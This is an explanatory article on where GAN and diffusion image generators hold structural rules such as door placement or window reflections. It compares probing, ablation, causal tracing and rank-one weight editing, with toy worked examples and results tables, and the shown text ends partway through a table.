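# Where Image Generators Hold Structural Rules, and Whether Locating a Rule Predicts the Effect of Editing It

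## What would it mean to find where a generator holds a rule?

An image generator is a neural network that makes new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. It learns regularities in how the parts of a picture depend on one another, without being told what a kitchen or a church looks like. These regularities are called structural rules.

A generator trained on photographs of churches, for instance, puts doors in buildings. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, could not make a door appear in the sky even by forcing on the parts of the network that draw doors. A generator trained on kitchens links bright windows to reflections, so adding a window to the wall brings a shine to the tabletop some distance away. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, reversed that link by changing the weights of a single layer, one stage of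 the network's computation.

Localisation is any procedure that assigns a behaviour to particular parts of a network. Someone who wants to repair a generator's bad shadows would like to know which parts to look at before editing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes localising first and intervening afterwards as an established pipeline. It also warns that a location does not explain how the network computes the behaviour. A more basic difficulty is that, even when changing a layer changes a rule, "the rule is in this layer" can mean several different things.

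### Rules, objects, styles and facts

Most localisation work on image generators does not concern structural rules. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that control objects, styles and facts. A style is the look a picture gets from the words "in the style of" and an artist's name, and a fact is, for example, which face the words "The British Monarch" should produce. In each case the generator has linked words to a look, whereas a structural rule links one part of the picture to another, usually without the prompt mentioning the link.

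Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, express a rule as a conditional probability, p(y|x), such as the probability of a shadow's length, y, given the sun's height, x. They distinguish such rules from features that combine freely, such as colour and shape, and from violations of common sense, such as hands with extra fingers or deserts under snow. The second distinction is less clear, because snow in a desert is much like a door in the sky. Both are out of place, and both could count as broken rules about what may appear where.

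The difference affects how researchers can test for a location. A single picture can show whether a tree is present, but to see a rule, a researcher has to vary x, hold the rest of the scene as steady as possible, and observe y. Removing every reflection from every kitchen would not show that the rule itself was gone, since the generator may have lost only the ability to draw reflections. Methods that alter the word for the thing under study are also hard to apply to a shine on the table when the prompt says only "a sunny kitchen", because the prompt has no word for the shine.

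The generator must also have learned the rule, because there is no point in searching for a rule it does not follow. Han and colleagues trained small generators on toy pictures of a sun, a pole and a shadow. A coarse rule required the sun and the shadow to be on opposite sides of the pole, and a fine rule required the sun, the pole's top and the shadow's tip to lie on one straight line. Of 2,000 generated pictures, about 30% lacked one of the elements, and only one of the rest broke the coarse rule. The fine rule held only loosely. In the paper's examples, two large public models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev, produced wrong shadows and mismatched mirror images. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on objects, style, colour and action, and left out number and viewpoint because the unedited model too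 often got those wrong.

### The machinery to be searched

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the other network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator starts from a random vector, which is a list of random numbers, and its first layer turns this list into a very coarse grid, often four positions by four. Later layers transform the grid and repeatedly enlarge it, and the last layer outputs the pixel colours.

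Each position in the grid carries many numbers, 512 of them in the layers where Bau and colleagues switched units on and off. A unit is one of these 512 channels, and its output is a map over the whole picture, with one number for each position. The unit is active where those numbers are high. A unit's or layer's activation is the value it takes while the network is making a particular image. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in a GAN, each position takes input only from its near neighbours. On a four-by-four grid those neighbours cover much of the scene, so a window can affect a distant table in the early layers, but on a fine grid a single layer carries the influence only a few pixels.

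Diffusion models work differently. In training, the computer mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε,

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

where αₜ shrinks as the step number t grows, so that the last xₜ is practically pure noise. The network receives xₜ, t and a caption, and learns to predict ε. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Many models do this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. One consequence for localisation is easy to overlook: the same layers run at every step, so a layer has a whole series of activations for one picture. A rule might depend on a layer early in the series and not late.

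The denoising network in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion is a U-Net. Its blocks shrink the grid, process it at its smallest size, and then enlarge it, while shortcuts carry detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Basu, Zhao and colleagues counted 70 layers of three types in it. Residual layers apply convolutions and add the result to their input. Self-attention layers pass information between all image positions. Cross-attention layers pass information from the prompt to the image positions.

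The prompt reaches the generator through a text encoder, a separate network that turns each word or word fragment into a vector. In cross-attention, two weight matrices turn these vectors into keys and values. The layer computes a query for each image position, compares it with all the keys, and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Self-attention does the same with keys and values that come from the image itself. An attention layer usually runs several of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices, called attention heads. Self-attention is the obvious place to look for a rule that connects a window to a table across the room, but the coarse convolutional layers could also hold it, as they must in a GAN without attention.

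Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and passes them through a long stack of similar blocks at a constant resolution. In multimodal versions such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, text and image patches share the same attention layers, so there is no separate cross-attention to inspect. Still, *FairFlow* (2026), a paper on stereotypes in these models, cites analyses in which only some layers strongly affect how well the image matches the text.

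### Four senses of "in"

A layer may hold a rule in the sense that an observer can **read** it there. The observer uses a probe, a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a property from activations. For the window rule, a sensible probe would use only the activations at the table's position to predict whether the wall has a bright window. Success would mean that information about the window has reached the table's position by that layer. This restriction to one position matters because, as Bau and colleagues observed in *GAN Dissection*, a GAN layer's full output contains everything needed to draw the picture, so it must contain information about any visible object. Barez and colleagues add that a flexible probe can score well by picking up accidental patterns in the data, and they recommend training a second probe on random labels for comparison. Even a good probe shows only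 that the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

Ablation means setting a unit, head or layer to zero, or to some neutral value, and recording what disappears. If reflections no longer follow windows, the network needed that part. If they still do, the part may still be involved, since the same information may also travel by another route.

Causal tracing, which Basu, Zhao and colleagues adapted from research on language models, looks for a layer that can restore what a corrupted prompt has removed. It uses three runs. The clean run produces the normal picture. In the corrupted run, the researchers add noise to the vector of a key word, such as the artist's name, and the style vanishes. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step. They then use a CLIP score, an automatic measure of the fit between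 image and text, to check how well the picture matches the caption. A layer that brings the style back on its own gets a high score. The test could not distinguish between layers in a simple GAN where all information passes through each layer in turn, because restoring any complete layer would restore the entire picture. It is informative when later layers have other inputs, as they do in a U-Net.

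To test a layer by editing, the researcher permanently changes its weights and looks at new pictures. By this definition, the layer holds the rule if the change alters the rule. Reading, ablation and restoration all concern the network as training left it. Editing creates a different network, so its results may not agree with theirs.

### A small network in which the four disagree

Consider an invented network whose only task is to set the shine R at one spot in a kitchen. Let w be 1 when the wall has a bright window and 0 when it does not. Five layers contribute:

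- a = w, which no later layer uses;
- b = w and c = w, two copies of the same signal;
- g = 1 if the surface at the spot is glossy and 0 if it is matt;
- e = 0, a layer that receives b as input but adds nothing, because its weights are zero.

The result is R = g × max(b, c) + e. On a glossy table this reduces to R = w, the ordinary rule. Suppose every test picture has a glossy table and the edit is meant to invert the rule to R = 1 − w, so that the table is dark under a bright window and shiny without one.

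| Layer | Can a probe read w? | Does ablation destroy the rule? | Does restoration bring it back? | Can an edit invert it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | no | no |
| b | yes | no | yes | no |
| c | yes | no | yes | no |
| g | no | yes | no | no |
| e | no | no | no | yes |

A probe succeeds at layer a, but every other test fails there because no later layer uses a's output. Ablating b makes no difference because c supplies the same value. But if noise wipes out a, b and c together, restoring b alone brings the shine back. No edit to b can darken the table under a bright window, since c still supplies a 1. The network needs layer g to produce a shine, but g carries no information about the window because its value is 1 in every test picture. Changing g can't produce a shine when b and c are both 0. Layer e does nothing in the original network, but with new weights that make e = 1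 − 2b, R becomes w + 1 − 2w = 1 − w, which is the inversion wanted.

That edit has a side effect on matt carpets, where g is 0. R used to be 0 for them regardless of the window, but after the edit a matt carpet in a windowless room is shiny.

The example network was designed to make the methods disagree, so it shows only that disagreement is possible. Real layers presumably do a little of everything, and their scores would vary by degree. Still, the example's redundancy is realistic, and Barez and colleagues name redundancy as a reason ablation results mislead. Methods have already disagreed about styles and objects in Stable Diffusion. In 2023, Basu and colleagues found little sign that restoring cross-attention layers mattered, but in 2024, Basu and colleagues reported that feeding a different prompt to a few of those same layers was enough to change the picture.

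### When would a location deserve trust?

Suppose a localisation method scores every layer for every rule. A researcher then applies the same kind of edit at each layer and measures edit success (how far the intended change appears) and collateral change (everything else that changes) on new images. The method can be trusted as a guide to editing if higher scores go with higher edit success and less collateral change. This should hold across layers, so that the score identifies a good layer for a given rule. It should also hold across rules, so that a rule whose scores are concentrated in a few layers is easier to edit than one whose scores are spread across many.

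Barez and colleagues propose a related check, intervention-effect agreement, which is the correlation between the importance a method assigns to a component and the measured effect of replacing that component's activations. A method could pass this check and still fail to predict the effects of editing, because replacing activations is different from rewriting weights. In the invented network, counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the correlation between restoration and edit success over the five layers is about −0.41.

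Much seemingly relevant evidence can't show whether locating a rule predicts the effect of editing it. If a team edits only the layer it located and gets the result it wanted, the same edit might have worked equally well ten layers further on. The team can rule that out only by also editing layers that the localization method scored low.

Edit success and damage to the rest of the image also have to be considered together. Bau and colleagues edited a face generator to produce more smiles, which is a test on an attribute rather than a rule. The unedited generator produced smiling faces 78.4% of the time. Their restricted edit to one layer raised this to 84.4%, and retraining all the weights raised it to 85.8%. But the average change outside the mouth, on a standard measure of perceptual distance, was 0.04 for the restricted edit and 0.40 for the retraining. Making an edit stronger tends to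 increase both success and damage, so a fair comparison between layers has to match the edits on one before comparing them on the other.

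## What happens when units in a GAN are switched off or forced on?

The mildest way to intervene in a generator is to overwrite some of its activations while it makes a picture, leaving its weights unchanged. Bau and colleagues developed this approach for GANs in *GAN Dissection*. They looked for units whose activation maps coincided with a kind of object, then forced those units off or on and checked whether the object disappeared or appeared. They used Progressive GANs, which train on tiny pictures first and then on larger ones. Each generator was trained on one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms.

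### Matching units to objects

Cutting a generator at some layer gives an early part, which turns the random vector z into activations r, and a later part, which turns r into the picture x. Bau and colleagues take one unit u from r, enlarge its map to the size of the picture, and mark the pixels where its value exceeds a threshold. Call that mask M. A separate network, trained on labelled photographs to recognise 336 classes of object, marks the pixels that belong to class c, for instance "table". Call that mask S. The match between unit and class is the area the masks share divided by the area they cover together, each averaged (E) over many random pictures:

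IoU(u, c) = E|M ∧ S| / E|M ∨ S|.

IoU stands for intersection over union. The threshold is chosen on a separate set of pictures so that the two masks share the largest possible fraction of their total information.

The scores are far below 1, the IoU for perfect agreement. One unit in a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matches sofas with 0.29. For two masks of equal area, 0.34 means that about half of each overlaps the other. But the tables differ in colour, material and viewpoint, so the unit doesn't simply follow one pattern of pixels. Many units can match the same class, as in layer 4 of the living-room generator, where 65 of the 512 units match sofas.

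These matches are most common in the middle of the network. In the living-room generator, the first layer has almost none, while layers 4 to 7 have many units that match objects or parts of objects. From layer 10 on, the units mostly match materials, edges and colours.

The method can only find things that the labelling network has a class for. When Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the 512 units of one layer, the descriptions agreed for 201 units, but the automatic method had no confident label for 47 of those. One of the 47 responded to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, which had no class. The network also has no class for a rule such as "doors go in walls". A high IoU shows that a unit matches an object, but not whether the unit has any part in a rule about that object.

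### Measuring what the units cause

It also leaves open whether the unit helps to draw the object at all. To test this, Bau and colleagues take a set of units U and a set of positions P in the layer's grid. For an ablation they set the chosen units to zero at those positions and let the later layers finish the picture, which gives xₐ. For an insertion they set the same units to a fixed high value k, which gives xᵢ. The value k is each unit's average activation at places where the object is present. The average causal effect of U on class c is then

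δ(U → c) = E[s_c(xᵢ)] − E[s_c(xₐ)],

where s_c is 1 where the labelling network finds class c and 0 elsewhere, and the average runs over random pictures and positions. To compare rare classes with common ones, they divide by how often the class appears in unaltered pictures. Suppose doors occupy 2% of the tested area normally, 5% after insertion and 0.5% after ablation. The raw effect is 4.5 percentage points and the normalised effect is 2.25. One drawback of this measure is that it adds together two different things. A set of units can score well because the object vanishes without them, or because the object appears when they are on, and the total doesn't show which.

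Objects usually depend on several units at once, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512. So the search gives each unit a number αᵤ between 0 and 1, for how strongly to intervene on it. A partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − αᵤ, and a partial insertion replaces it with αᵤk + (1 − αᵤ)r. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂,

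where the second term penalises intervening on too much. The search starts from the IoU scores, and Bau and colleagues keep the 20 units with the largest α.

In a generator of conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 such units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were equally hard to remove from bedrooms, though paintings sometimes replaced them. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it. Conference rooms have chairs almost by definition, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

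If that is right, the resistance is itself a sign of a structural rule. But the explanation may just be that 20 units are too few. A generator with 65 sofa units in one layer can presumably still draw sofas after losing 20 of them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence for this in the follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, published in PNAS. In a kitchen generator, they found that the peak activation of unit 314 predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture has a large window. Yet the generator often draws large windows when unit 314 is inactive, so other units must be able to produce them.

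The follow-up also tested removing trees from pictures of churches. Zeroing the 20 units of layer 4 that best matched trees cut tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Trees are optional in a picture of a church, so they should be easy to remove if the "required object" explanation is right, yet nearly half of the tree pixels remained. This isn't decisive evidence against the explanation, because the units were chosen by IoU rather than by causal effect, and a better set of 20 might have removed more.

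When switching off units did remove a tree, the picture showed walls and windows in its place, as if the tree had been hiding them. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator computes more of the scene than it displays. That may be right, but the later layers might instead fill the gap to match the neighbouring wall, and the ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A door in the sky

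The door experiment comes closest to testing a rule. Bau and colleagues forced on the 20 door units in layer 4 of a church generator at one position at a time, using the same values each time. Layer 4 has only 8 × 8 positions, so each corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square in the finished 256 × 256 image.

The results depended heavily on position. On a building, a door often appeared, and its size, orientation, material and style suited that building. Doors appeared especially readily where there was a window or brickwork. An existing door could grow larger. No door appeared on trees or in the sky.

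To trace the signal, they measured how much each later layer's activations changed, dividing each unit's change by that unit's usual magnitude. The change was small at layer 4 and grew through the network to a peak at layer 12. At layer 14, the last feature layer, the effect was stronger when the position was in or near a building than when it was near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, describes this as later layers vetoing the door.

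The 20 units therefore represent doors in a fairly strong sense, because forcing them on is enough to produce a door on a suitable wall, but they don't hold the rule about where a door can stand. The intervention set them to the same values everywhere, so the difference between the results on wall and sky came from the surrounding activations and how later layers processed them. Someone who wanted to allow doors in the sky would need to edit something other than these units.

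A hypothetical unit in a later layer shows how this can happen. Let d be 1 where the door units are on, let w be 1 where the surroundings are wall, and let the later unit draw a door with strength max(0, d + w − 1). The strength is 1 on a wall with d = 1, but 0 in the sky with d = 1 and on a bare wall with d = 0. The rule that doors appear only on walls is in how the later unit combines d with w, but ablation and insertion would both point to d, because doors disappear without it and appear on walls with it. Changing the later unit carelessly also causes errors. If we drop the −1, a door appears in the sky whenever d = 1, but a door also appears on every bare wall.

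In this toy, setting d to 2 would also force a door into the sky, so the size of the forced value matters. The follow-up used a different setting. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 door units by IoU alone and forced each one to the level it exceeds only 1% of the time. They tried every position in 10,000 pictures, for a total of 640,000 insertions, and counted the new door pixels automatically. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially on top of a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. So the result doesn't depend on one way of choosing the units or one value for k. But it comes from only one kind of generator and one rule, and a much larger value might still force a door into trees or sky.

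The tracing also did not identify the layer where the rule is enforced. The average change peaks at layer 12, which shows that the signal spreads and grows but not which layer blocks doors in the sky. Bau and colleagues say they could not determine how the later layers suppress the signal. There may be no dedicated block. The later layers would rarely if ever have received door signals surrounded by sky during training, so perhaps they never learned to draw anything from that combination. That would matter considerably to an editor, who would have to add the missing ability instead of relaxing a block.

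Half of the positions used in the search for door units already had a door, and at the other half a door would appear if all 512 units were set to their door values. Bau and colleagues left out most of the sky and trees because doors would not appear there. That makes sense for finding units that draw doors, but it means they were not looking for units that could make a door appear in the sky.

The experiment also bypasses the layers before layer 4. In an ordinary picture, the door units are presumably off in the sky because the early layers don't turn them on there. If so, the generator applies the rule at two stages, first when the early layers determine where the door units turn on and again when the later layers turn them into pixels. Insertion tests only the second stage. An edit that made the later layers draw doors anywhere could leave ordinary pictures unchanged, because the door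 units would still be off in the sky.

### Exchanging channels between two pictures

Zero and k are both artificial values, and a layer may never have received them in such combinations. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, avoid part of this problem by borrowing the values from a second picture. They generate two pictures from random vectors z₁ and z₂ and record one layer's activations for each. Then they take a group of channels 𝓔 from the second picture and all the other channels from the first, and let the later layers turn the mixture into a hybrid. The influence map of the group is the average absolute change at each pixel:

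IM(𝓔) = E | Y(z₁ with 𝓔 taken from z₂) − Y(z₁) |,

where Y is the finished picture and the average runs over independent pairs z₁, z₂.

The researchers group channels without having to name any objects in advance. They compute a map of each channel's influence on the image, smooth it, keep the quarter of the pixels where the influence is strongest, and group channels with similar maps. For portraits from a variational autoencoder, a generator that learns by compressing and reconstructing pictures, three groups worked best. One mainly affected the background, one the face and one the hair. When the researchers repeated the three-way grouping on partly different sets of channels, over 90% of the channels shared between sets were assigned to the same group. Agreement was considerably lower with four groups. A simple GAN gave similar results.

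The hybrids fit together well. For example, hair from one portrait could be moved to another without a visible seam. Like the doors that match their buildings, this suggests that the later layers adapt inserted features to their surroundings.

Changing a single layer was sometimes not enough, which matters for localisation. In BEGAN, a GAN that generates faces at higher resolution, Besserve and colleagues had to exchange channels in two successive layers, 5 and 6, to get a noticeable effect. They attribute this to the larger number of layers. Exchanging two successive layers also worked better than one in BigGAN, which generates objects from a thousand classes. BigGAN has shortcuts around its blocks, and each block receives the random vector and the class label directly, so information about the original picture can re-enter after the exchange. This kind of redundancy makes an intervention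 at a single layer look weaker than it should.

Some BigGAN hybrids combine things that don't usually go together, such as a teddy bear in a tree, whereas the door experiment failed to put a door in the sky. The two results aren't directly comparable, because making a hybrid exchanges whole maps in two layers and can bring a good deal of context along with the object, while the door experiment changed 20 units at one position. A few striking examples also don't show how often such combinations fail.

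### Changing the random input at chosen layers

A different way to divide a GAN is by depth. In StyleGAN, a later design than the Progressive GAN, every layer receives its own version of the random input. The network first turns z into an intermediate code w, and layer ℓ then receives

y⁽ℓ⁾ = A⁽ℓ⁾w + b⁽ℓ⁾,

with its own weights A⁽ℓ⁾ and b⁽ℓ⁾. An experimenter can thus change the code for some layers and leave the others as they were. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, did this with a generator of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms.

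They generated 500,000 pictures and had existing classifiers score each one for properties such as "indoor lighting". For every property they took the 2,000 highest-scoring and the 2,000 lowest-scoring pictures and found the flat boundary that best separated the two sets of codes. Moving a code at right angles to this boundary, in direction n, should strengthen the property. The score for a property is the average gain over K = 1,000 new pictures,

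Δs = (1/K) Σ max(F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0),

where F is the classifier and λ is a fixed step of 2. For the layer-by-layer analysis they moved y⁽ℓ⁾ instead of z. They also showed 20 people the results of changing different layers and asked which layers suited each property best.

| Property | Best layers, out of 0 to 13 | Answers that chose those layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0–1 | 95% |
| Objects | 2–5 | 90% |
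| Attributes such as lighting | 6–11 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 12–13 | 75% |

Layout here means the viewpoint, which Yang and colleagues measured from where the line between two walls falls in the picture. The units in *GAN Dissection* follow a broadly similar order, with objects also in earlier layers than materials and colours, though the layer numbers of the two designs don't correspond exactly.

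Unlike most work on units, Yang and colleagues' study made the same kind of change at layers that were well suited to it and layers that were not. When they tried to turn a bedroom into another kind of room by changing layers 0 and 1, the viewpoint shifted at random. Other directions had the same result at those layers, and even a colour direction changed only the layout. Increasing the indoor lighting through all the layers also altered the furniture, but changing only layers 6 to 11 did not. So the choice of layer affected both whether the edit worked and what else it changed. This doesn't count as a successful prediction, though, because the score used to pick the best layers is itself the measured effect of making the change.

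Changing a code is also different from changing a rule. When Yang and colleagues changed the codes of living rooms to make them more like bedrooms, sofas became beds and pillows, while a lamp could stay in place. The generator still put bedroom furniture in bedrooms. In the notation p(y|x), they had changed x, the kind of room, but not how y depends on x. The order of layers may help researchers decide where to start looking for a rule about layout or lighting, but it doesn't locate the rule.

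### The cost of switching off more units

If switching off 20 units is too few to remove an object, more can be switched off. The best measurements of how switching off units affects picture quality come from attempts to remove flaws. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units of layer 4 that were most active in visibly broken parts of pictures, and set them to zero. They judged the result by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, with lower being better. It fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original in 72.4% of comparisons. The short account, *On the Units of GANs*, also reports an improvement in what appears to be the same test, but with different figures. There, FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11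 and people preferred the repaired picture in 79.0% of comparisons.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, labelled 2,000 pictures by hand as flawed or normal and trained a classifier on them. They used a heat map of what drove the classifier's decision as a rough outline of each flaw. A unit's defective score is the average IoU between its map and these outlines. They compared switching off the highest-scoring units of layer 6 with an earlier automatic method from *GAN Dissection*, which picks units whose most strongly activating pictures have a bad FID. The table shows the FID for 1,000 flawed pictures from each of three generators.

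| Treatment | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with bad FID off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with high defective score off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Gradual correction over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Switching off the units that the older method located made pictures of faces worse than leaving the generator unchanged, and slightly worse than switching off random units. The same procedure improved pictures of churches and bedrooms. Switching off random units made pictures worse in all three generators, whereas it had a negligible effect in *GAN Dissection*.

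Switching off more units made the images worse overall. In one picture of a church, a stain in the corner shrank as more units were switched off, but the trees and the church deteriorated. Across whole sets of pictures, Tousi and colleagues found that FID rose steeply with the number of units. Which units they switched off also mattered. Two automatic rankings each missed some of the units behind a certain texture error in their top 20, so the error remained, but switching off 15 units chosen by hand removed it.

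Their own remedy weakens units instead of switching them off. In each of layers 1 to 6, it multiplies the 20% of units with the highest defective scores by 0.9 × (1 − the unit's score), with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Human judges then called about half of the corrected pictures normal. The method still removed glasses from some faces, changed the angle of a head, and altered the structure of a church while repairing its door.

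Some of the flaws in these tests are broken structural rules, such as bedroom walls that don't connect or churches with an impossible structure. The FID figures combine these with stains and odd colours, so we can't tell whether the structural flaws improved as much as the others. Ablation probably works better on stains, because it can remove an unwanted signal but can't directly supply a missing relation between two parts of a picture. Even unwanted signals can be hard to remove cleanly this way. When Bau and colleagues tried to remove watermarks from a church generator's output, zeroing 60 units distorted the pictures and still left visible watermarks in four of 1,000 pictures, while changing one layer's weights along a single direction left none.

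## Can a rule be changed by editing one layer of a GAN?

The edit that left no watermarks in the church pictures uses Bau and colleagues' method from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. The method changes a trained GAN's weights so that all its future pictures follow a new rule, using one example of the rule or a handful. Retraining the generator on so few examples tends to fail. StyleGAN2, one of the generators they edited, has 30 million weights, enough to reproduce the examples without learning anything that carries over to other pictures. So they change the weights of only one layer, and only in one or a few directions.

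### A layer as a memory

The choice of direction comes from a model of memory that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described independently in the 1970s. The memory is a matrix W that stores pairs of vectors, each with a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Multiplying W by a key should return its value, so Wkᵢ ≈ vᵢ. If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ does this exactly, because multiplying it by one key makes the terms for all the others zero. A matrix with N columns can hold at most N pairs this way. If there are more keys, or they aren't at right angles, one instead chooses the W that minimizes the total squared error, Σ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖².

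Bau and colleagues treat a convolutional layer as a memory of this kind. In a layer that receives 512 channels, outputs 256, and lets each input position affect a 3 × 3 patch of the output, the key is the list of 512 numbers at one input position. The value is what that position contributes to the output, which is 256 numbers at each of nine positions, or 2,304 in total. The layer adds up the overlapping contributions from all positions. Treating the layer this way rearranges its weights into a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns without changing the computation.

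The view is useful because positions with similar keys tend to show the same sort of thing, even in different pictures. A rule might then be a pair such as "at the top of a tower, draw a pointed roof", where the key stands for the place and the value for what the layer draws there. On their project page, Bau and colleagues say that one rule corresponds to one line of memory, which an editor can rewrite freely. They present this as a hypothesis about trained networks, as Bau does in his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

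### Overwriting one entry

Let the columns of K be the keys and the columns of V the values. If training has given the layer the weights W₀ with the smallest squared error, then setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The matrix C = KKᵀ records how strongly the input channels vary together, and researchers can estimate it by running the generator on many random inputs.

Now suppose a user wants the key k∗ to return a new value v∗. The new weights W₁ should still have the smallest possible error on the stored pairs, but they must also satisfy W₁k∗ = v∗. Adding this condition with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector with one number for each row of W, gives

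W₁C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk∗ᵀ. Because C is symmetric, this means

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.

The stored values V have dropped out, so the edit can be computed without them. The edit is rank-one because it adds a multiple of the same vector, d = C⁻¹k∗, to every row of the matrix. The direction d depends on the key being changed and on the statistics of all the keys. The new value v∗ affects only Λ, and the condition W₁k∗ = v∗ gives Λ = (v∗ − W₀k∗)/(dᵀk∗).

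These formulas also predict what happens to every other key k. Its output changes by

(W₁ − W₀)k = (v∗ − W₀k∗) × (dᵀk)/(dᵀk∗).

Every key therefore receives the same change as k∗, multiplied by a number that measures its overlap with k∗. That number is 1 for k∗ and 0 for any key at right angles to d. An edit made on one tower generalises to other towers because their keys overlap with the first tower's key, and it will also cause collateral change in chimneys if their keys overlap with that key.

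The derivation assumes that training left the layer with the lowest-error weights, but the same formula follows without that assumption. Minimising the change to the layer's present outputs, ‖W₀K − WK‖², subject to Wk∗ = v∗ gives the same solution. So the edit can work even if the layer is far from an optimal memory, and a successful edit is only weak evidence that layers store rules as separate entries.

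### An example with two channels

Consider a layer with two input channels, two output channels and three stored keys: (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Then

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and C⁻¹ = ⅓ × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that each key returns itself. The edit should make k∗ = (1,0) return (0,1) instead. The direction is d = (⅔, −⅓), and dᵀk∗ = ⅔. The output has to change by (−1, 1), so Λ = (−1.5, 1.5), and the new weights are

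W₁ = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]].

| Key | Overlap with k∗ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0,1) | −0.5 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1,1) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| (1,2) | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The output for (0,1) changes, even though (0,1) is at right angles to (1,0), because it is not at right angles to d. A simpler edit that adds (v∗ − W₀k∗)k∗ᵀ would have left the output for (0,1) unchanged but moved the output for (1,1) to (0, 2). The squared errors on these two keys would then total 2, while the edit above reduces the total to 1 by spreading the error across both keys. The only key in the table whose output doesn't change is (1,2), which the layer had never stored. The method minimises the total error over all the stored keys and doesn't guarantee that the output for any particular key stays the same.

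In a talk about the work, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, Bau (2020) says that changing W only in direction d avoids changing other rules. Strictly, this holds only for rules whose keys do not overlap with k∗. A layer with 512 input channels has much more room for such keys than the toy layer. If the keys pointed in random directions after a rescaling that evens out their statistics, two of them would typically overlap by only about 4% (1/√512). But keys in a trained generator are not random, and those for related things, such as doors and windows, presumably overlap much more.

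### Editing a real generator

A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix. It may also add a bias, normalise the result, apply a nonlinear function and, in StyleGAN2, rescale the channels according to the random input. There is then no formula for Λ, although closed-form solutions return in edits of diffusion models, where the matrices are linear. Bau and colleagues keep the direction d and search for the remaining numbers by gradient descent:

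Λ₁ = the Λ that minimises ‖v∗ − f(k∗; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖,

where f is the whole layer. In the example of 512 input channels, this leaves 2,304 adjustable numbers out of about 1.2 million. Their preferred version lets all the layer's weights move and then, every ten steps, removes any part of the change that lies outside the permitted direction.

A user specifies the edit on example images. To put hats on horses, for instance, the user copies a hat from a rider, pastes it onto one horse's head and marks a few other horses' heads. The copied features become the new value, and the marked heads determine the direction. If one direction isn't enough, the method uses the several directions that best distinguish the marked places from the layer's usual activations. The number of directions is the rank of the edit.

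The edited generator put hats on horses in many poses, although its training pictures included no horses wearing hats and the original generator never drew one. The published examples are the 12 pictures out of 1,000 that matched the edit's direction most closely, so they show the edit's clearest results but not how often it works.

### Domes, smiles and watermarks

Bau and colleagues measured the effect of three edits on 10,000 pictures. Two replaced the domes in a church generator's pictures, one with pointed spires and the other with trees. The third gave faces open-mouthed smiles. Putting trees on towers comes closest to changing a structural rule, because it changes which objects can appear where.

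In the table, "changed" is the share of dome pixels that a labelling network assigned to the new category after the edit. "Damage" is the average perceptual distance between the old and new pictures outside the domes, where 0 means no difference.

| What the edit could alter | Spires: changed | Spires: damage | Trees: changed | Trees: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen directions, preferred search | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
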